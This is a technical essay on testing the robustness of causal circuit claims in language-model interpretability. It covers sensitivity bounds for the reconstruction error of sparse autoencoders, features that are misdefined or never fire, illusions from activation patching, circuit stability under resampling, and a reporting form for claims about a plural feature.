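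For the claim about P, a researcher could start with a small dictionary and add the novel features one at a time. Each is a variable that the original analysis actually omitted, so its two partial R² values can go on the same graph as the leave-one-out points. Stitching also keeps P's direction fixed, whereas switching to the larger dictionary might split P into several features. Leask and colleagues did not measure how strongly their novel features affected any particular circuit. But Leask et al. (2024) warned in an earlier workshop version, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, that researchers may be using dictionaries that lack features crucial to their task.

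### Specialised dictionaries for rare concepts

Enlarging a dictionary is an inefficient way to find rare features. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, relay an estimate that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary with a billion features. They instead trained a general dictionary further on text from one field. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text. The resulting features covered more of the rare physics terms than features from further training on general text.

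They also tested whether such features affect behaviour. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were male and all the nurses were female, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They then removed the features that contributed most to this reliance and measured accuracy on whichever of the four groups (male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses) the classifier handled worst.

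| Features removed from | Accuracy on the worst group | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No dictionary (original classifier) | 24.4% | – |
| General dictionary | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised dictionary | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General dictionary cut to an eighth of its size | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| The same small dictionary after specialised training | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialised dictionary had 908 active features on this task, and the general one had 602. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra features, which they say explain some of what the general dictionary left in its error nodes. This is good evidence that omitted features can matter to a behaviour. How much they matter depends on the procedure, since retraining reduced the gap between the two full-sized dictionaries from 12.5 percentage points to 0.5.

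The cut-down dictionary is a leave-out test that removes thousands of features at once. The group kept the first 4,096 of 32,768 features regardless of what they represented, which is close to the random omission that Diegert and colleagues imagine.

### Whether the recovered features are representative

Recovered features are unrepresentative of the omitted ones, which are probably smaller or rarer. Training reduces the average squared error, and capturing large or common directions reduces it most, so a dictionary tends to learn small or rare ones last. In Leask and colleagues' series, the first doubling of the dictionary reduced the error from 2.72 to 2.22, but the last reduced it only from 1.21 to 1.14.

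A rare feature may have little effect on an average. If it moves m by 5 on one prompt in a thousand, it changes the average by only 0.005. But a feature that is rare in ordinary text may be active on every prompt in an experiment if the researcher wrote them all from one unusual template. A small feature can also have a large effect on the next layer, and many weak features can add up to a strong omitted variable.

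A researcher can check whether the causal strength of novel features declines as the dictionary grows. If the strongest novel feature could bias P's coefficient by 20 per cent after the first doubling, and by 14, 9 and 5 per cent after the next three, another doubling would be unlikely to produce a feature strong enough to defeat the share claim. A sequence of 20, 6, 18 and 11 per cent would not support that conclusion, because it shows no steady decline.

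Dictionaries trained on a different objective provide a second sample. Muhamed and colleagues also trained some to reduce the largest errors instead of the average error. In a small model trained on children's stories, this lowered the errors on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. Such a dictionary should miss different features from an ordinary one, so agreement between the two samples would be more convincing than either alone. Neither sample covers the nonlinear part of the error, and Engels and colleagues found that this part hardly shrank as dictionaries grew.

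### Negative controls

A negative control is a case where the true effect is known to be zero. If the analysis finds an effect anyway, the size of that effect measures the bias.

Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so a feature at a token after the verb cannot affect the model's choice of verb. It may still be correlated with m, because the whole sentence has a common topic and style. Suppose the researcher regresses m on such a feature, with the same labelled features as controls, and finds a coefficient that implies a change of 0.6 logits, all of which is bias. If omitted variables distort P's coefficient to a similar extent, the true value could be 2.9 instead of the estimated 3.5, and the share claim still holds. The distortion may not be similar, though, since P occurs earlier in the sentence and may share different causes with the verb.

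Researchers can compare the effect of patching P with the effects of patching randomly chosen features. They pick, say, 200 features from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly as P, and patch each in the same way. If P moves m by 3.5 and only two of the 200 move it by more than 1.0, an arbitrary direction of that size is unlikely to affect m as much as P does. Some of these features may really affect the verb, so their effects show what is typical and need not be zero. Matching matters because, as the tests on GPT-2 showed, random vectors disturb a network much less than real activation differences of the same length.

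### Models with a known circuit

Researchers can also build a network whose circuit they know, for example by writing a short program and converting it into a transformer's weights. They can then hide some of its features, calculate a bound from the rest, and see whether the bound contains the true effect.

Suppose the network has 20 features that affect the verb, and five of them are hidden in each trial. One possible rule is to assume that the hidden features together are no stronger than the strongest visible one. If the resulting range contains the true effect in only 82 of 100 trials, the rule sets the limit on their strength too low. Doubling the limit might raise this to 97, but the wider range would also leave more true claims unconfirmed. A useful test has to report both how often the range contains the true effect and how many true claims it fails to confirm, because a range that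 allowed any effect would always contain the true one.

The same test can address the main objection to benchmarking. The researcher first hides features at random, then hides the smallest and rarest ones, which dictionary training tends to miss. If the rule succeeds in 97 trials when features are hidden at random but in only 80 when the smallest and rarest are hidden, it depends on the hidden features resembling the visible ones.

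Testing these bounds would require both known circuits and reconstruction error, but Yin and colleagues' tests of CircuitLasso had only known circuits. Networks built from programs may also have less overlap between features and less self-repair than trained ones. A rule is probably not worth using if it fails on them. The next, harder test should be on a trained network, with features hidden from that network's largest available dictionary.

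## When the dictionary's features are themselves wrong

A bound on the remainder assumes that the labelled features are correct. It limits how much an omitted variable could change P's effect, but it doesn't show whether the network uses P at all.

Unlike an omitted variable, a *misdefined* variable is included in the analysis, but its label is wrong or it corresponds to nothing in the network. In Furia and Torkar's comparison, the language variable would have been misdefined if someone had labeled a third of the Java projects as Python. No assumption about programmers' skill would correct that error.

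Features can be misdefined even when the reconstruction error is small. Two different sets of features with the same sum leave the same error, so any bound calculated from the error is the same for both.

### Different features with the same sum

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that if an activation varies along only one direction, infinitely many sparse autoencoders can reconstruct it perfectly. Let the activation be av, where v is a unit vector and a is positive. Choose any unit vector u at right angles to v and any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and define two features:

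d₁ = cos θ v + sin θ u

d₂ = cos θ v − sin θ u

If both have strength a / (2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly av. (Negative values of a need two more features that point the opposite way.) Every choice of u and θ gives a different perfect dictionary. At 60 degrees, for example, if a second training run replaced u with a direction perpendicular to both u and v, its features would have a cosine of only 0.25 with those from the first run.

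Ablating one of these features gives a misleading result. At 60 degrees, deleting d₁ produces an error with the same norm as the activation, and most of that error lies along u, where the activation had no component. A researcher would conclude that the network depends on d₁, although much of the damage comes from breaking a cancellation between the dictionary's features.

One direction often dominates the variation in real activations. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, a few huge values put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. They ranked features by how much zeroing each one worsened the model's predictions, then looked for a counterpart to each, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in a dictionary trained from another random seed. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had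 no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Leask and colleagues found differences between dictionaries of different sizes, but the dictionaries that Delisle and Tan compared had the same size and training data.

Variance explained did not reveal the problem. The Qwen dictionaries explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

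This is a serious problem for circuits, because researchers often choose features by this kind of ranking. Delisle and Tan tested the consequences on verb agreement by patching five of the top 50 features to switch the model between "is" and "are". A trial succeeded only if patching in values from a sentence with a different subject number switched the verb and patching in values from a sentence with a different non-subject noun did not. In Pythia-1.4B, no trial succeeded with the usual ranking. Success rose to 31.9 per cent when they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, and to 37.5 per cent with dictionaries trained after removing that direction. In Gemma-2-2B, where the direction is less dominant, success was 64 to 65 per cent in every case.

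The training objective is partly responsible. The dictionaries limited how many features could be active but not how strong they were. The two slanted features need a total strength of a / cos θ, but a single feature along v needs only a, so a penalty on strength favours the single feature. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

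### Transcoders that use another mechanism

A transcoder can also produce the right output by a method that the network doesn't use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example. The network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two ReLU units per input. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same units. Olah then repeated one data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises this point and outputs all three values together. Training rewards this because using one feature is sparser than using three, although the network still computes each value separately.

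Suppose, for illustration, that the extra feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs. At the repeated point, it correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If x₁ falls to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The reconstruction is perfect at the repeated point, yet the feature wrongly makes each output depend on all three inputs. Adding back the reconstruction error, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their local replacement model, would change nothing because the error at that point is zero.

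As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. In the toy problem, this removed the memorising feature but slightly distorted some of the others. He describes the work as very preliminary. He also doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match the Jacobian perfectly, because concepts that share neurons add noise to it.

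Cross-layer transcoders have a further weakness, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). Its toy network has four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and whether exactly one of c and d is true, and the second layer checks whether both conditions hold. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognised combinations of the original inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. In the resulting circuit, the first layer's two comparisons play no part in the answer, but cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real network.

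The usual sparsity penalties encourage this shortcut because they increase only slightly when an active feature writes to more layers. One version depends on the length of the feature's concatenated output vectors. If the penalty is proportional to that length, a feature with four output vectors of length 1 adds √4 = 2 to the penalty, whereas four separate features with one such vector each would add 4.

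The evidence from language models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while transcoders trained for each layer had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a well-known software licence. The completion looked like a memorised lookup with the cross-layer transcoder, but like general verb features plus a memorised correction with the per-layer transcoders. Nobody knows which explanation is right. If this bias affected a circuit for verb agreement, P's total effect on the verb could be correct while the intermediate steps in the diagram were wrong.

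### Features that match a concept but never fire

A dictionary with the correct feature directions doesn't guarantee correct feature strengths. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that a sparse autoencoder may fail to recover the underlying variables even with the right dictionary and perfect reconstruction.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined a small network that represents 22 concepts well in 8 dimensions. In a well-trained dictionary, every concept had a matching feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, ignoring sign. But two of those features, with cosines above 0.999, were never active on 500 inputs that contained their concept.

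The network had stored some pairs of concepts as opposite directions along one axis. The dictionary learned a single feature per axis, and because feature strengths can't be negative, the feature responded to only one concept in each pair. The feature's strength was already zero for the other concept, so ablating it had no effect on that concept. When Bal added one of these features with a negative sign, the missing concept's output changed about 310 times as much as the average output for the other concepts. A researcher who relied on ablation would wrongly dismiss a direction that the network can use.

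It is unclear how common this is in practice. Bal's headline figure of 77 per cent counts the nearest match for all 22 concepts in a poorly trained dictionary, including matches with cosines below 0.90. In a repeat run, 18 concepts had matches that met the 0.90 threshold, and 3 of the matched features never fired. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published GPT-2 small dictionary, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven had matches that met it, too few to estimate a rate, and one of those matched features never fired.

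### A patch that opens an unused path

As in Grant and colleagues' small network, a patch can change the output by switching on a unit that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network whose three internal units take the values (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit also equals x but does not affect the output.

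Suppose we run the network on input 1 and patch the direction halfway between the first two units with its value from input 3. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch switched on the second unit using a difference between the inputs that came from the first unit, so the patched direction only appears to carry the input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where the task was to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8 per cent.

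At least three quarters of that layer's dimensions cannot affect its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the patch reduced the preference by only 13.5 per cent. If the rest of the direction had carried the signal, removing the inactive part should have made little difference. A direction in the residual stream did much better on the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. (Above 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

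In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Geiger also co-authored the 2024 conference version of the paper they criticise.

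The original paper partly supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the toy network, choosing different axes makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They think real cases are different because a similar change of axes would have to mix separate parts of the model, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

The dispute matters less if the claim is only that patching a direction controls the output, because the experiment tests that directly. A claim about how the network normally chooses a verb also needs evidence that ordinary inputs activate the path. Dictionary features should be less vulnerable than directions chosen for their effect on the output, because training selects them for reconstruction. But patching thousands of features and keeping those with the largest effects restores some of the risk.

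### Rival circuits

Méloux and colleagues have reported that several incompatible circuits can explain a single behaviour. This can happen even if every feature is real. For example, one circuit could check whether exactly one of a and b is true by computing "a or b" and then ruling out "both". Another could compute "a without b" and "b without a" and accept either. The two circuits give the same output for all four possible inputs but have different internal parts. A tipping point for the first circuit would not show whether the network uses the second.

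A researcher can distinguish the two circuits with an intervention that would affect them differently. Suppose only a is true and a patch switches on the signal for "both". The answer should change from yes to no if the network uses the first circuit, but stay the same if it uses the second, which doesn't depend on that signal.

### Tests for misdefined features

Retraining the dictionary from another random seed exposes features that depend on chance, such as the slanted pairs. It is less likely to expose features that consistently result from the objective or the data. A transcoder retrained on the same repeated data point would probably memorise it again, and another cross-layer transcoder could skip steps for the same reason as the first. The researcher should therefore also change the sparsity penalty, the training text or the type of dictionary.

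Comparing responses to perturbations can catch errors that remain after retraining. The researcher makes the same small change to the inputs of the real layer and the transcoder, then compares how their outputs change. Larger perturbations are also needed, because two mechanisms can have the same derivatives at one point and differ elsewhere. To detect skipped steps, the researcher has to hold an intermediate layer's output fixed in the real network and check whether the effect disappears as the circuit predicts.

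A sensitivity parameter for measurement error could cover some of the remaining doubt. Suppose the strength recorded for a feature is its true strength plus random error that is unrelated to the true strength and to the verb. In a simple regression, this error shrinks the feature's estimated effect by a factor called the *reliability*:

λ = variance of the true strength / variance of the recorded strength

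Suppose, with invented numbers, that regressions estimate an effect of 3.5 for P and 2.0 for an uncorrelated rival Q. If the dictionary measures P without error, P's true effect is 3.5 and Q's is 2.0/λ. The claim that P has the larger effect then fails if λ for Q is below 2.0/3.5, or about 0.57.

Training a second dictionary can help estimate λ. The researcher finds Q's counterpart in it and correlates the two features' recorded strengths over the same prompts. If the dictionaries make equally large but unrelated errors, that correlation equals λ. A correlation of 0.8 would put Q's true effect at 2.5, and the claim about P would hold. However, dictionaries trained with the same objective probably share some errors, which would make the correlation higher than λ.

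If a control feature's recorded strength contains random error, controlling for it removes only part of the feature's influence. The rest acts as an omitted variable, so the partial R² bounds already apply to it.

Training a dictionary with a penalty on feature strength tends to make its recorded strengths systematically too low. Bal kept the same features active but recalculated their strengths to minimise the reconstruction error, and the average strength rose by 22.5 per cent. If P's true strength were also 22.5 per cent higher than recorded, patching it would move only about 82 per cent of the true amount. Assuming a linear effect, the correct figure would be about 4.3 instead of 3.5, which would strengthen the share claim.

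All these corrections assume that the feature measures something the network computes. The memorising feature in Olah's transcoder has no true strength to recover, and λ is undefined for it. If a feature fails the perturbation tests or disappears when the dictionary changes, the researcher should redefine it before calculating any tipping point.

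## What a circuit study would have to record and report

To check a tipping point, readers need to know which claim it belongs to, which prompts it covers and how the researcher measured the remainder. Interpretability papers have no standard way to report these details.

### What papers disclose now

Lin and Liu's May 2026 audit is the most direct evidence on current practice. It covered ten papers from four lines of work: finding circuits, training sparse autoencoders, matching networks to simpler causal models, and probing, which looks for concepts in activations. One coder searched each paper's main text for identification assumptions, the conditions under which the experiments would support the causal claim.

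None of the ten papers had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them in passing. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining what else had to be true, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, including Makelov and colleagues' study of patches that open an unused path, aimed to expose failures of such scores.

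The extension to 30 papers, which also found no such section, relied on two coders who read only abstracts and publication details. They agreed on how much a paper disclosed for only 57 per cent of the papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how the disagreements are resolved. Coders who see only the abstract have to guess even when the main text is clear, which weakens Lin and Liu's argument that the disagreement supports their case because clear statements would be easy to classify. The ten papers are better evidence, even though only one person coded them.

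Lin and Liu want conferences to require five things of authors who use causal language:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to support a causal claim, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could refute it, a sensitivity analysis, or a finding that would count against it.
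5. Explain how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu ask authors only to state what their own interventions already assume, not to adopt econometric methods. This is their reply to the objection that formal disclosure is premature in such a young field. The reply is convincing because anyone who patches P and credits it with the result already assumes that the patch did not open an otherwise unused path.

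Another objection is that the sections would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from checklists filled in as a formality, and they provide templates for each method. Their reply is weaker here, because templates also make boilerplate easier to write. A tipping point is harder to copy from another paper because it depends on the study's own threshold and measurements.

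### Sampling error

Suppose a researcher measures P's effect as 3.5 logits on 192 pairs of prompts (the numbers for P are again illustrative). Another 192 pairs would give a slightly different figure, so a report needs an interval for this sampling error as well as a tipping point.

Certified Interventional Fidelity (Asiaee, July 2026) is a method for calculating the interval. The researcher first declares a distribution of prompts, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The target is the average score over both distributions. For patching, the score can be the share of the normal behaviour that the patch restores, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

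A study's result can depend heavily on which interventions it declares. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, then swapped unit values between images to see whether the smaller network still behaved like the original. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best of the smaller networks agreed with the original in 99 per cent of trials. With a 50 per cent chance, agreement fell to 69 per cent.

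An ordinary 95 per cent interval is valid only if the researcher chose the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps checking and stops when the interval clears the threshold will make false claims too often. A *confidence sequence* solves this by giving an interval after every run, with a 95 per cent probability that all of them contain the true average. The simplest version divides the 5 per cent chance of error among the runs. After n runs, the interval extends this far on either side of the estimate:

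√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

After 200 runs this distance is 0.19. It would be 0.10 for the same kind of interval with the number of runs fixed in advance, so allowing early stopping roughly doubles the interval's width.

Another version gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It simulates a gambler who bets against each possible value of the average, and it rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the gambler's money by 20. The correct value has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever being ruled out. Asiaee tested both versions on a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences with the right name. The betting version needed 102 prompts to establish that the circuit restores at least 90 per cent of the behaviour, and the simpler version needed 1,875.

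These guarantees need a score with fixed limits, but limiting the score hides prompts on which a patch overshoots or reverses the effect, so the researcher should also report the spread of the raw logit shifts. If the researcher tried 200 features and reported the best, the interval for that feature is too narrow. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent error rate by 200. Alternatively, the researcher can choose P on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

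Asiaee is explicit that the method addresses estimation and not whether an explanation captures the causal structure.

### Whether another sample would give the same circuit

Sampling error also affects which parts end up in the circuit. Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, and reran the whole search on each. Across three models and three tasks, including verb agreement, two of the resulting circuits shared on average 56 per cent of the connections found in either. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an overlap of about 80 per cent.

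The instability arises partly because effects vary between inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often close to half its mean, and the standard deviation of gradient estimates often exceeded their mean.

The search settings also affect which circuit is found. For a year-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings produced a circuit that shared only 9 per cent of its connections with the most typical circuit. For verb agreement in the same model, the overlap was at least 53 per cent under all seven combinations. But each of those verb-agreement circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. Different settings can therefore produce similar circuits that do not reproduce the full model's behaviour.

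Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 80 per cent over at least 100 resampled datasets. They acknowledge that this measure counts all connections equally, so a circuit could have a stable core while the weak connections around it change. For a claim about P, it is more useful to know how often P appears in the resampled circuits and how much its effect varies.

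Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn resampling into a guarantee. They run the search on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts, deleting each prompt with probability p. A component is certified as part of the circuit if the search would include it in more than a share τ of such subsets, and certified as outside if the search would exclude it that often. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves the component out. With 99.9 per cent confidence, a certified decision stays the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

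r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, their usual settings for images, r is only 1. Raising r to 5 at the same τ requires deleting about 90 per cent of the prompts each time, which can leave the search with too little data. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections.

The wrong feature can still get a certificate if a search picks it consistently. Components the method leaves out become part of the remainder, so a smaller certified circuit leaves more for a sensitivity analysis to cover.

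### Null tests

Some methods produce an explanation even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the large number of brain regions tested found some that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly recommends checking an interpretability method by applying the whole method to a network that cannot contain the mechanism. In its example, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could still partly predict whether film reviews were positive.

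Twenty null results are enough for a basic test. If the real result is stronger than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Using a random network as the null for P would take a lot of work, because it would need its own dictionary. Shuffling the labels takes less work. The researcher flips a coin for each pair of prompts to decide which sentence to treat as plural, then repeats the search and patches the strongest feature it finds. Repeating the search matters because P was the strongest of thousands of features, and the strongest of thousands can look strong by chance.

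This test can rule out luck in the search, but not an omitted variable. An unlabelled direction that varies with the noun's number would affect the real result but not the shuffled ones, just as P does.

### The choice of ablation

Méloux and colleagues also varied the size of the perturbation used in the search. They added random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens in GPT-2 small, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The search found different circuits as the amplitude changed, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2.

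Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the choice between zero ablation and mean ablation made little difference. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and removed them by each method. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of neurons.

The two findings are compatible because Li and Subramani kept each circuit fixed and changed only how they removed it, whereas Méloux and colleagues repeated the search. Only the search uses a cut-off, so a small change in a component's score can move it in or out of the circuit.

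A correlation of 0.97 does not guarantee that two ablations give the same tipping point, because the correlation would be 1 even if one ablation always caused losses 30 per cent larger than the other. Li and Subramani measured a circuit's necessity by comparing the effect of removing it with the effect of removing random components. For the head-and-block circuits that the RelP method found, average necessity was 0.11 with zero ablation and 0.14 with mean ablation. A difference of about a quarter could decide a claim close to its threshold. Neither study compared these ablations on reconstruction errors, and in the Gemma-2-2B experiments the choice of ablation mattered more for errors than for features.

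The search method can make an even larger difference. For the same task and model, the head-and-block circuits found by two gradient-based methods, RelP and EAP-IG, overlapped by only 23 per cent on average, less than the 56 per cent overlap between two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Li and Subramani also found that circuits of dictionary features in Gemma-2-2B varied greatly between examples of the same task. A report about P should therefore name the search method and give the share of prompts on which the method selected P.

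### A report form

The form below is filled in for the claim that P carries at least half of the effect of changing the noun.

| Item | Entry for P |
|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | Patching P moves m by at least 50 per cent as much as changing the subject noun does. Threshold chosen before the test |
| Prompt distribution | 192 pairs from one template, "The [noun] in the [place]", with nouns drawn at random from a published list. None of the pairs helped to select P |
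| Intervention | P takes its strength from the singular partner at the subject noun, and all later layers respond |
| Estimate | 3.5 of 5.0 logits, or 70 per cent |
| Remainder | The reconstruction error at P's layer, the other features there, and everything in other layers |
| Measured effect of the error | P's effect is 2.7 to 3.8 with errors from 20 other prompts, 3.2 with the average error and 2.9 with the error set to zero |
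| Sensitivity parameter | The reduction in P's effect, in logits, that a different error could cause. Chosen because swapping errors measures it directly |
| Tipping point | 1.0 logits, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Benchmark | The worst tested error reduces P's effect by 0.8. Varying the plural-determiner feature reduces it by 0.4 |
| Not covered | Other templates, simultaneous changes to errors in several layers, and whether P's direction represents only plural subjects |

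To get the interval, the researcher subtracts half the noun's effect from P's effect for each pair. The average difference is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.4, the standard error is 1.4/√192, or 0.10, and the interval is about 0.8 to 1.2. This assumes the researcher fixed the number of pairs in advance.

The margin for this claim is already narrow, and it disappears at the lower end of the interval, where the tipping point is no larger than the reduction from the worst tested error. The researcher could fairly conclude only that P probably carries more than half of the effect on prompts like these. The claim that P pushes the model towards the plural verb is much safer, because an error would have to remove all 3.5 logits to overturn it, more than four times the largest reduction measured.

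A study based on recorded activations could use the same form, with a robustness value or E-value calculated for the stated threshold as the tipping point.

### Forward passes and storage

Most of the extra work consists of short runs of a network that the researcher has already loaded.

| Measurement | Runs per pair |
|---|---|
| Plural prompt, singular prompt and patched prompt | 3 |
| 20 borrowed errors, the average error and a zero error, each with P at both values | 44 |
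| Four benchmark features with five borrowed values each, with P at both values | 40 |
| 20 shuffled-label tests | 20 |
| Total | 107 |

For 192 pairs this comes to 20,544 runs, compared with 576 for the basic experiment. At ten tokens per prompt, that is about 205,000 tokens, which a model the size of Gemma-2-2B should process in minutes on one graphics card. Repeating the search on resampled prompts need not add much computing time if the researcher stores the scores for each prompt. Anani and colleagues reused stored results this way to run 1,000 searches in about 2.4 times the time of one.

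Storage is also manageable for short prompts. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers per token at each of 26 layers. At two bytes per number, the errors for a ten-token prompt take about 1.2 megabytes, and those for all 384 prompts about 460 megabytes. If each prompt had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 46 gigabytes, and it would make more sense to publish the prompts, the dictionary and the code so that others can recompute the errors.

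Checking whether P is misdefined costs far more, because the researcher has to train new dictionaries.

### How a reviewer could spot a flattering bound

A researcher can make a fragile claim look robust without reporting a false number. The easiest way is to report the tipping point for a weaker claim. For example, a paper might claim that P carries most of the effect but report a tipping point of 3.5 logits, which is the tipping point for the claim about P's sign. A reviewer can detect this by recalculating the tipping point from the estimate, the total effect and the threshold.

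A weak benchmark can also make a claim look more robust than it is. In the earlier regression example, the bias needed to overturn the share claim was more than 14 times what a variable as strong as the feature for text about education could cause, but only 1.6 times what one as strong as the plural-determiner feature could cause. The reviewer should ask for a comparison with the strongest known feature that could plausibly affect the verb, and for a full list of the features the researcher tried.

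The borrowed errors can also be too similar to the originals. If all 20 come from sentences that differ by one word, they will hardly change P's effect. The report should compare the distances between these errors with the distances between errors on ordinary prompts. It should also give the number of prompts before and after any filtering. If the report includes only one ablation, the reviewer should ask for the others.

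*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that researchers can define a task so that their preferred explanation wins, and asks them to report their choices. For example, comparing P with three rivals assumes that no fourth rival matters. A dated plan would show whether the researcher chose the threshold, prompts and rivals before seeing the results. Without such a plan, the reviewer can use the published code to change one choice at a time. If a reasonable change brings the tipping point below the benchmark, the researcher should report that result next to the original.
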